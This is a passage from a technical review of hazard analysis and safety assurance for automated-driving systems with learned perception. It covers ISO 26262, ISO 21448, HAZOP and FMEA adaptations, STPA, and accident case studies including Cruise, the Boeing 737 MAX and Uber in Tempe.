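or one in 200, although one wheelchair user in five goes undetected. Near a hospital where 10 per cent of pedestrians use wheelchairs, the same detector would miss about 2.1 per cent of people, four times as many. The National Academies call such a mismatch between training data and conditions of use "distribution shift". It is especially troublesome because training tends to achieve a low average error by accepting more mistakes in rare cases.

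### Confidence in proportion to risk

The last principle, that confidence should match the software's contribution to risk, depends on integrity levels. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) see two obstacles to extending these levels to machine learning. One is that the standards prescribe measures for software without stating how effective they must be, so nobody can show that a new measure, such as a second check of all the labels, is as effective as an old one, such as a code review.

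The other obstacle is the gap between the failure rates that safety standards allow and the error rates of learned models. A SIL 4 safety function may fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Adler and Klaes estimated in 2022 that models for common classification tasks misclassified between one in 1,000 and one in 10 inputs, even after developers had applied many of the usual safeguards.

These figures are not directly comparable, because one demand on the brakes involves many images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses this to include a detector in a fault tree for emergency braking. The calculation treats each missed detection as a random failure with a constant probability. Suppose version B brakes only if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least three of five successive images, and it misses 5 per cent of pedestrians in any one image. The probability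 of three or more misses is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about one in 860, which is far better than one in 20. But the formula assumes that the misses are independent. As the paper acknowledges, the network is deterministic and its errors are systematic. Five images taken within a fraction of a second are nearly identical, so if a dark coat against a dark wall causes the first miss, it will probably cause the other four. In the extreme case where all five detections succeed or fail together, the probability of failure stays at 5 per cent, more than 40 times the calculated figure.

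### The missing fault model

Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar suggested a common reason for many of these difficulties. For hardware and conventional software, engineers have fault models, which are validated theories of how things go wrong. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that hardware techniques such as FMEA work because engineers know what each part should do and have measured how often it fails. For code, engineers know the logical rules it follows and the mistakes programmers tend to make. In both cases, they use the theory to decide what to control and what to test.

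Troubitsyna and colleagues conclude that no comparable theory exists for trained models. Engineers know many ways training can go wrong, including bad labels, too few rare cases and misleading backgrounds. But they can't calculate how many bad labels a dataset may contain before the detector misses too many pedestrians, or tell which test would expose an unsuspected dependence on zebra stripes. Because nobody has established which steps of a training procedure matter, making it stricter gives less assurance than making a coding procedure stricter. For now, the seminar report proposes limiting learned components to functions whose failure people can accept, and using these less critical applications to gain experience.

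Salay and colleagues seemed to take the opposite view in 2017. They accepted that machine learning has its own kinds of fault, such as a flawed training set, but argued that the usual failure analysis still applies because the component fails like most software, by giving a wrong output for some input. Both positions can be right. Engineers can plan what the car should do if the detector misses someone knowing only that this can happen, but they need to understand the causes to predict when it will happen or to prevent it.

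Researchers are trying to supply parts of the missing theory. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, add a class of "reasoning failures", often triggered by a shift between the training data and the data in use. Their system detects such shifts during operation and lowers the confidence assigned to the component. It then combines that confidence with other possible failures in a Bayesian network, which links causes and effects by probabilities. This should help when the surroundings change measurably, but probably less when someone wears a dark coat on an ordinary evening. McDermid and colleagues also think the established models of how faults lead to failures need reconsidering for autonomy and machine learning.

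### What an early check of ISO 26262 found

In 2017, Salay and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the problem by going through the 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. They advised against "end-to-end" learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, because it leaves no stable components to analyse. They therefore assumed that developers would use machine learning only within components, as in version B, and concentrated on the 34 techniques for individual components.

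About 40 per cent of these techniques did not apply. For example, a rule against reusing variable names has no meaning for a network's parameters. Other techniques needed adapting, such as a walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code step by step. Many carried over directly, including tests at the boundaries of the input range and fault injection, since testers can deliberately break a network's connections. But most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over directly were for the lower integrity levels.

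In their 2018 follow-up, Salay and Czarnecki separated two causes, the lack of a specification and the difficulty of understanding how a network works internally. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and calculated how much remained usable.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
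| Complete specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector usually has both problems. The percentages count methods without measuring how well each one works, so they do not show how much safety is lost. They suggest that making networks easier to interpret would mainly help with reviews and analysis, and do little for testing unless engineers also had a better specification.

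ISO has since replaced that edition and published two documents on matters it left out. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in cars. Developers now have far more guidance on data and training than in 2017. But Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability from the vehicle's safety down to its AI parts and gives no specific method for it. In 2024, the Dagstuhl participants found that engineers still relied only on test evidence for learned components and had no established framework for arguing that a component is safe because it was developed through a good process.

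### How much of this is due to learning?

Engineers often draw the development process as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side and tests checking each level up the right. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has said that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". In his account, a rigorous process gives engineers good reason to expect a safe system before testing starts, and the tests then confirm or refute that expectation. Engineers have less reason to expect a safe system when part of it is learned from data.

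Nolte and colleagues agree, but argue that machine learning is not the only cause of the problem. A driverless car works in an open context, meaning surroundings so varied and changeable that its designers cannot list every situation in advance. This would undermine the designers' expectations even if they wrote all the software by hand. Nolte and colleagues recommend starting with the behaviour of the whole vehicle and deciding later how to implement it, and they illustrate this with a hypothetical example.

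An automated car has to obey traffic law and pose less risk than human drivers in comparable conditions. Its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, is straight inner-city streets with one lane in each direction and parked vehicles along the side. The car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step into the road.

The analysts first look only at the car's behaviour, before anyone has to decide whether it uses a neural network. The hazard, as Nolte and colleagues use the word, is the potential injury of a vulnerable road user. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to slow down in time, and the resulting event is a collision with the pedestrian. The safety goal is therefore that the car must prevent collisions with vulnerable road users.

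The next step is to ask why the car might behave this way although nothing has broken. The car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. This is a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming in specification or performance that can cause harm without a malfunction. It arises because the specification does not mention that the streets contain hidden areas from which people may emerge. The triggering condition, which turns the shortcoming into hazardous behaviour, is a pedestrian in such an area.

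The analysts then add hidden areas to the car's model of its surroundings and require a new ability, "responding to occluded vulnerable road users". They break this down into functional requirements and then technical ones. Machine learning matters only at the end. If trained models handle perception and decisions, the developers must include such scenes in the training data, which leads to a dataset requirement that the training set contain labelled hidden areas.

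Hand-written software would also have needed the missing requirement, because Version A's radar can't be relied on to find a pedestrian behind a van either. With the braking figures used earlier, a car can stop within 8 metres only if it is travelling at about 35 kilometres per hour or less. If a pedestrian could step out 8 metres ahead, that limit applies to any car with those brakes and that delay, whether its software is hand-written or learned from data.

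Nolte and colleagues call the case a "rough textual example", and its last step, the dataset requirement, does not state how many hidden areas the images must show or how reliably the network must recognise them. A network trained on these images might still fail to slow the car down. The choice of case also favours their argument, because the main mistake is a forgotten requirement. If the detector had missed a pedestrian in plain view who was wearing a dark coat, a better analysis of the street might not have helped. They do accept that some problems are specific to AI, including networks that nobody can interpret, outputs that shift sharply after slight changes in the input, and doubts about whether the data are sufficient.

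McDermid and colleagues reach a similar position from safety engineering. They argue that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", but that engineers must supplement them. For example, engineers should still look for any single part whose failure would cause an accident, but they also need to ask how the system could misperceive its surroundings, and which of its decisions would be dangerous even if it perceived them perfectly. The York group continues to develop this approach, most recently in Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. In 2024, McDermid and colleagues admitted that their method did not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs, which is where a fault model would help most.

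### Sorting the difficulties

Two imaginary changes to version B can test these views. In the first, the car stays on the same streets, but programmers replace the detector with hand-written recognition code. In the second, the detector stays the same, but the car drives only in a fenced yard with constant lighting, where everyone wears identical orange vests.

| Difficulty | Hand-written code, same streets | Same detector, fenced yard | Mainly due to |
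|---|---|---|---|
| Designers cannot list every situation | Remains | Mostly disappears | Open context |
| Designers forget hidden pedestrians | Remains | Shrinks, as they can map every corner | Open context |
| "Pedestrian" has no complete definition | Remains | Shrinks, as the vest can define it | Open context |
| Nobody can read how the component decides | Mostly disappears | Remains | Learning |
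| Code coverage reveals little about behaviour | Mostly disappears | Remains | Learning |
| Engineers lack a validated fault model | Mostly disappears | Remains | Learning |
| Training images do not match conditions of use | Returns as wrong assumptions in the code | Shrinks | Both |
| The component fails to flag unfamiliar objects | Depends on the rules | Shrinks, as few such objects appear | Both |

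Nolte and colleagues are largely right about requirements. The Dagstuhl argument is stronger on the evidence for the component itself, since the detector in the yard still has no fault model. The two causes in the last row make each other worse. New kinds of vehicle keep appearing on streets, and the National Academies explain that a network tends to learn only the features it needs for its training task. If a new object differs in some other feature, the network may treat it as a familiar one. Version A would not have this problem with a large metal object, because its code measures distance and does not need to identify the object.

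The first imaginary change is also less realistic than the second. Salay and colleagues suspected that pedestrian recognition can't be fully specified and may require machine learning. If they are right, developers use learning largely because the context is open, so the difficulties of learning and of an open context will usually occur together.

Developers can more easily change the conditions and system around a learned component than the component itself. Burton and colleagues describe restricting driverless cars to mapped areas and limited weather, giving learned components narrow tasks, and checking their outputs against other sensors. These measures make the car less useful or more expensive. A rule against driving in fog works only if the car can detect fog, and the National Academies warn that a learned fog detector will also make mistakes.

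## How are hazards identified when perception or decisions are learned?

Version B of the braking function can fail to brake even when the camera works and the code has no bugs, for example because the detector misses a pedestrian with the low sun behind them. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so car makers need a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. The standard applies to functions that depend on sensing and interpreting the car's surroundings correctly, from emergency braking to fully automated driving. It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not cyberattacks, deliberate abuse or well-established functions such as airbags. ISO is preparing a second edition, which has been a working draft since July 2026.

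### From low sun to a collision

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, illustrate both kinds of functional insufficiency, in performance and in specification, with a truck that has sheets of ice on it. An automated car behind the truck can't observe the ice properly, so it doesn't increase its distance. This is a performance insufficiency, and the ice on the truck is its triggering condition. If the ice falls, the car makes the evasive manoeuvre its designers specified, but that manoeuvre is inadequate. This is a specification insufficiency, and the falling ice is its triggering condition.

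In version B, the detector performs poorly in glare, and low sun is the triggering condition. The hazardous behaviour is that the car does not brake. Someone comes to harm only if a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver doesn't brake either.

Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour". Its diagrams explain the term through functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, but the standard defines both of these through hazardous behaviour, so the explanation is circular. Two teams that read the terms differently will count different events when they calculate a risk. Putze and colleagues propose keeping ISO/IEC's general definition of a hazard and defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to one.

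Analysts start with the behaviour of the whole vehicle and look for causes later. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) uses HAZOP guide words at this stage, such as "no" braking or "less" braking than the situation needs. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), analysts can drop a behaviour if people can generally control it or if it causes no injury. For the remaining behaviours, they set an acceptance criterion for how much risk is tolerable and search for insufficiencies and triggers. If the risk is too high, engineers change the design and the analysis starts again.

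The standard's example of an acceptance criterion is that an emergency braking system should not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's vehicles travel 600 billion kilometres a year and have 200,000 such collisions, the limit is one false braking per 3 million kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this limit is cautious because not every false braking leads to a collision. It is also generous, because the comparison counts all rear-end collisions, including those that emergency braking can't prevent.

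### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, depending on whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. For version B, they might include these:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian on a clear road at noon | Area 2: a pedestrian in front of a low sun |
| Unknown | Area 4: a pedestrian in a carnival costume, whom the detector would find although nobody has tried it | Area 3: a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, whom the detector would miss |

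Developers have to make hazardous behaviour less likely in area 2 and reduce the risk from area 3 to an acceptable level, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. If a test driver comes across the pedestrian with the mirror, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. If the developers then improve the detector enough, the scenario moves to area 1.

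Conventional systems also have unknown unsafe scenarios (area 3), but version B probably has many more than version A because anything that changes an image could matter. Developers can't measure area 3 by listing its scenarios, since a listed scenario is no longer unknown. They therefore look for these scenarios on real roads before release and keep monitoring the cars afterwards.

### Calculating the risk

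For a known trigger, analysts can estimate how often a hazardous event will occur:

rate of hazardous events = rate of trigger × P(hazardous behaviour given the trigger) × P(exposure)

Exposure here means that someone is in a position to be harmed. Suppose a car meets low sun 0.01 times per hour, or once in 100 hours of driving. The detector then misses a pedestrian with probability 10⁻³, and a pedestrian is in the car's path with probability 10⁻³. These figures are only illustrative, and they give

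0.01 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

or one event in 100 million hours. This happens to equal the ISO 26262 target for random hardware failures at ASIL D, but it covers a single trigger. Rain, dark clothing and reflections each add their own term, and a hundred triggers of the same size would bring the total to 10⁻⁶ per hour. The sum leaves out area 3 altogether. On the other hand, it counts dangerous situations rather than injuries, and in version B the driver may still brake.

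The hardest factor to estimate is the chance of hazardous behaviour given the trigger. Developers can estimate how often low sun occurs from weather and driving records, and how often pedestrians appear from traffic observations. But the chance of a miss depends on the trained network, and nobody can calculate it from the design. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 10⁻³, developers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. With the figures above, a car meets a pedestrian in low sun once in 100,000 hours, so 3,000 encounters would take 300 million hours of ordinary driving. Developers therefore have to stage or simulate most of the encounters and argue that the network would respond to real ones in the same way.

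Developers also have to decide what counts as a miss, since a single missed image is usually harmless. Czarnecki and Kuwajima work backwards from the hazardous behaviour to the patterns of error that would cause it. At 50 kilometres per hour, version B has to start braking about 15 metres from a pedestrian. If the pedestrian comes into range at 40 metres, the car has 1.8 seconds before that point, or 36 images at 20 images per second. Missing the first 20 may not matter, but missing all 36 means the car brakes too late. The 10⁻³ in the calculation has to be the probability of such a long run of misses, which developers can't read directly from the error rate for single images.

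The other two factors can also be misleading. The sun is low in the morning and late afternoon, when many people walk to or from school and work. If a pedestrian is five times as likely to be in the car's path at those times, the result rises to 5 × 10⁻⁸. Under ISO 21448, developers are to account for this kind of dependence. Putze and colleagues add that exposure depends partly on the automated car itself. A car that drives more slowly than people do, or takes other routes, will encounter different situations, so figures from human driving may not apply to it.

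### Guide words for perception

The calculation is only useful if analysts have found the relevant errors and triggers. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, names HAZOP and STPA as the two methods analysts use most often for automated driving. In one HAZOP of an automated lane-centring system, analysts applied seven guide words to 24 functions and found 113 hazardous malfunctions. Those guide words, such as "loss of function" and "locked function", suit components that malfunction but are less helpful when a camera system works normally and still misreads the road.

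Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, went back to the original HAZOP guide words and gave them meanings for perception. They also added "intermittent". Most of their examples come from real vehicles:

| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The system misses something relevant | Pedestrians partly hidden by trees |
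| As well as | It reports something that is not there | A Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck |
| Other than | It assigns the wrong class | A Tesla took the moon for an amber traffic light |
| Late | It identifies an object too late | An Uber test car identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before fatally hitting her |
| Intermittent | Its output changes from image to image | The same car repeatedly reclassified her |

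Each time the Uber car's software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movement, so at one point it predicted that she would move along the road rather than across it. The same reclassifications might have done little harm in a car that kept the record. To judge whether a perception error is dangerous, analysts therefore need to know how the rest of the system uses the output.

The analysts first describe a scenario, including the type of road, the weather and what the function should achieve. They then carry out an ordinary HAZOP on each item of information the function needs and record the consequences separately for different types of road.

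One row in their analysis of lane centring covers the drivable area, the part of the scene where the car may go. The guide word "as well as" is used here to consider whether the system might also accept an area beside the road as drivable. The car could then end up on the hard shoulder or verge of a motorway, or enter a cycle lane or mount the pavement in a city. The possible causes are misinterpreted camera data, a value outside the expected range, and a conflict between the sensors and stored data. Engineers might respond by requiring the software to check the camera's result against a map.

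Molloy and McDermid worked through lane centring and cruise control, with further tables for functions such as emergency braking. They concluded that the method is feasible and that the effects of a deviation can depend on the road and operating mode. Some deviations were physically impossible, such as a negative distance to the car in front, and simple code can reject those. They did not test whether the new guide words help teams find more hazards.

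The tables also have weaknesses. Almost every row on lane centring lists "Incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause, which doesn't explain why a network misreads an image. An overestimated distance would make the car brake too late, as the distance rule in version A shows, but the emergency-braking table lists the effect as braking too early. The cruise-control table lists the effect correctly. Analysts may therefore get an effect wrong even when a guide word prompts them to consider it.

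Decisions are harder to analyse than perception. A perception error occurs when the system's output differs from what is there, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that prediction and planning have no such reference to compare against. A prediction can be faulty because it rules out a likely turn by another car, even if that car goes straight. Hawkins cites separate guide words for planning, including "conflicting" and "physically not possible", but analysts still have to agree on what a reasonable decision would have been.

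### HAZOP at three levels

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, look for more specific causes by carrying out a HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the inside of the network. At each level, they divide the subject into parts, such as labelling or feature extraction, and combine guide words with what each part does. Their case study is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. One row from each level shows how the causes change:

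| Level | Part | Deviation | Effect | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data flow from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic trajectory | The sensor briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
| Development | Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | People make mistakes in labelling | Check the labels |
| Network | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Loss of image information | Unsuitable settings in a layer that condenses the image | Choose a suitable type of layer |

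Qi and colleagues call the effects at the two lower levels "latent hazards", because a wrong label can't hurt anyone until a vehicle uses a model trained on it. They also introduce guide words for machine learning, such as "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered and "incapable" for data that nobody can label.

In the case study, "erratic trajectory" came up in several parts of the system, which the study cites as a reason to deal with it early. The system-level analysis identified misclassification as a possible cause of a crash, but it could not cover remedies that depend on how developers train the network. Lower-level analyses supplied some of those remedies.

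Connecting the levels proved difficult. Qi and colleagues suggest matching guide words, so that "no action" by the vehicle is traced to "no localisation" by the model, but they concede that experts may choose different words for the same cause. They also sketch a Bayesian network of causes, threats and remedies, but its figures are illustrative, and experts would have to supply real ones. A team using the method on version B could list mislabelled wheelchair users at one level and missed pedestrians at another, but without a fault model it couldn't quantify the link between them.

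### FMEA for the training process

*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues) applies FMEA to the process of making the model instead of to the model. Manufacturers already use process FMEA to identify how each step on a production line could go wrong. The paper divides machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the model in use. For each step, its template lists possible failures, causes and good practices. The team using the template then rates how severe each failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number.

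In one row, the step is "Preprocess Data" and the guide word is "missing". The failure is insufficient processing. Its cause is poor handling of missing values, which can bias the model. The remedy is a standard procedure for cleaning data.

Suppose the developers of version B have a program that deletes images with too many overexposed pixels. It would remove many pictures taken in low sun, leaving few to train the detector. On scales from 1 to 10, a team might rate this failure 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 360. The failure is hard to detect because the same program probably cleans the test images too, so the test results would look good. The score helps a team rank its problems, but 360 does not mean twice the risk of 180. The suggested remedy, a standard procedure, wouldn't help here because it could delete the glare images just as consistently.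 The team would have to count how many images the program removes in each kind of light.

The method has no completed case study, and Schmitt and colleagues leave demonstrating its benefits to future work. For now, the template is best regarded as a well-organized checklist. Such a checklist would still be useful to developers, because many of the mistakes it lists are easy to make.

### Hazards from components without an integrity level

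Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that it would be a mistake to save work by restricting these analyses to components with an integrity level. Components below ASIL A are rated QM, for "quality management", and many engineers assume that such components cannot cause SOTIF hazards.

Their example is a driver-assistance function that steers on motorways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. If the car is on a similar road near a motorway, a learned perception component may wrongly place it on the motorway, so the system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car may then follow a wrong path, leave its lane and hit something.

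The ratings under ISO 26262 are S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. They add up to 6, one short of the 7 needed for ASIL A, so the function is rated QM. ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of the initial screening. Because severity and controllability are both above zero, analysts must go on to assess the remaining risk. Low exposure can therefore reduce the ISO 26262 rating to QM without ending the ISO 21448 analysis.

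Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk in their example exceeds the acceptable limit. They show that a QM rating does not justify skipping the analysis, but they don't show how often such components cause unacceptable risk. However, they give a good reason to doubt the original rating, which relied on the driver to activate the function only where it is safe. Drivers may not know exactly where that is, especially when the car itself offers the function.

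The proposed requirements also show how much a component can depend on the rest of the system. One component may misjudge whether the car is on a suitable road at most once in ten hours, while the example target for the whole car is 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre. At 100 kilometres per hour, one error in ten hours is 10⁻³ errors per kilometre, so to meet the target, the driver, other safeguards and luck would have to keep 999 out of 1,000 errors from becoming undesired events.

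### Can analysis of the parts find hazards of the whole?

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that FMEA and similar hardware techniques look for component defects and miss failures that emerge from the system as a whole. The usual reply is that nobody should use these techniques alone, and the paper also says that FMEA belongs inside a wider framework that covers system behaviour. Schmitt and colleagues write that their method is "not designed to be a stand-alone tool". Molloy and McDermid assume that a team has already analysed the vehicle with a method such as SACE, and Qi and colleagues include a system level in their analysis.

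This answers the objection to the methods, but it relies on the wider analysis to find the hazards. In Molloy and McDermid's procedure, each scenario description includes the hazards that the earlier analysis identified. If that analysis missed a hazard, the perception team has little reason to look for its causes. Hazards that come from safety measures are especially easy to miss.

### A fallback manoeuvre that caused harm

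On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from a legal report and a technical report that Cruise commissioned.

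The car pulled over to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of another crash. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to move again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds, when the manoeuvre was already under way. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them. The car stopped early because her body made a wheel slip. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

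The technical report identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman says this shows why engineers have to consider functional insufficiencies as well as defects. In the terms of ISO 21448, the software's failure to recognise what had happened was a performance insufficiency. There was also an insufficiency of specification, because the car was allowed to move after a collision without first locating the pedestrian or waiting for remote staff. The triggering condition was a person under the car, where the car's body partly blocked its laser sensors.

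Learned components also contributed before the impact. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone in time. It then tracked her and the other car on paths consistent with a collision, but did not account for a possible collision between them. When she entered its lane again, she was about 6.6 metres away. According to the technical report, braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The illustrative braking figures for version A are consistent with this, giving a stopping distance of about 5.9 metres at that speed.

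California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. The department also said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging, so the suspension was not purely a judgement on the design. The two reports are limited as evidence because parts of the technical one are blacked out, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

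Cruise staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as an "insane hypothetical". This exact sequence of events would have been hard to predict, but the analysts could have identified the hazard without predicting it, by asking when it would be dangerous for the car to move after a collision. One of the more obvious answers is when a person is trapped underneath.

A HAZOP of the perception system might have found that the software could mistake a frontal impact for a side impact. That error did no further harm while the car stood still, but it became dangerous when another part of the system responded by telling the car to pull over. Koopman suspects that the designers wanted to get cars out of the way quickly after public criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic. Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door but can be fatal when someone is under the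 car, so analysts have to examine the command together with the situations in which the car might carry it out.

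## How does hazard analysis based on interactions work, and can one analysis cover both kinds of system?

Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian although no hardware or software had failed. Interactions also mattered more than broken parts in two earlier cases that official investigators documented in detail. In one, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners running conventional software crashed. In the other, an Uber test car with learned perception hit and killed a pedestrian.

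### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor, and these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and either of two sensors measured too high an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

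The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this function. According to its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, and about 59 degrees higher on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few movements. The two crashes killed 346 people.

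A component fault contributed to the Lion Air crash, although MCAS itself worked as Boeing had specified. The final report by Indonesia's KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that a sensor was miscalibrated and that maintenance crews had not caught the problem, as The Phnom Penh Post reported. But on the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same false reading, switched off the electric control of the stabilizer and landed safely.

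Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the stabilizer movement. Boeing tested this with pilots in a simulator that reproduced the movement but not the false sensor reading that could cause it. On the real flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with warnings that the speed and altitude instruments disagreed. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions.

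An ordinary FMEA would include a sensor that reads too high, so engineers could notice without a new method that one sensor could trigger MCAS. It was easier to overlook that the same fault would both make MCAS push the nose down and distract the pilots Boeing relied on to bring it back up.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away, and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The table shows some of what the software recorded.

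| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, so Molloy and McDermid's example, in which it did so 1.2 seconds before the impact, is wrong. Each time the software reclassified her, it erased the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would keep walking across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians.

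When the software detected an imminent collision, with 1.2 seconds left, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay in case a false alarm made the car brake violently, and relied on the operator to react in the meantime. But the software gave no alert when the delay began. The operator had been streaming a video on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car was still travelling at 63 kilometres per hour.

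The car, a Volvo, also had factory-installed emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

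The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The perception software's errors mattered too, but prompt braking, an alert, Volvo's system or an attentive operator might each have made up for them. Uber had delayed the braking, left out the alert, disabled Volvo's system and failed to keep its operator attentive.

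### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), an accident model that treats such cases as failures of control. It is the theory behind STPA. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) contrast STAMP with the reasoning behind FMEA and fault trees, in which analysts examine parts or events separately and then combine the results. That approach works if each part behaves the same in the system as it does alone and no feedback loops connect the parts. With STAMP, analysts instead examine what keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, or constraints. For example, air traffic control enforces a minimum distance between aircraft.

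The basic unit of the model is a control loop, in which a controller gives commands, or control actions, to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses commands using a control algorithm, such as a program or an operating procedure, and a process model, which is its information about the current situation. If the controller is a person, the process model is what that person believes about the situation. A controller with a wrong process model can cause harm even if nothing has broken.

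Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors normally also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software therefore registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

The later accidents can also be described in terms of wrong or incomplete process models. MCAS's process model contained the wrong angle of attack. The Lion Air pilots' process model left out MCAS because, according to The Phnom Penh Post, the flight manual and training did not cover it. The process model in Uber's software represented a woman crossing the road as standing still or moving along the road.

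Control loops also exist at higher levels. A company controls its test operators through training and supervision, and a state controls the company through its testing rules. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the factors in Herzberg's death.

STAMP is so broad that almost any accident counts as inadequate control, including one that begins with a broken part. This breadth makes it useful for organizing an investigation, but it also means that a good fit with past accidents is no evidence that an analysis done beforehand would have prevented them.

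### The four steps of STPA

STPA applies the model to accidents that have not happened yet. Leveson and Thomas illustrate it with an airliner's wheel brakes, which a computer can apply automatically on landing.

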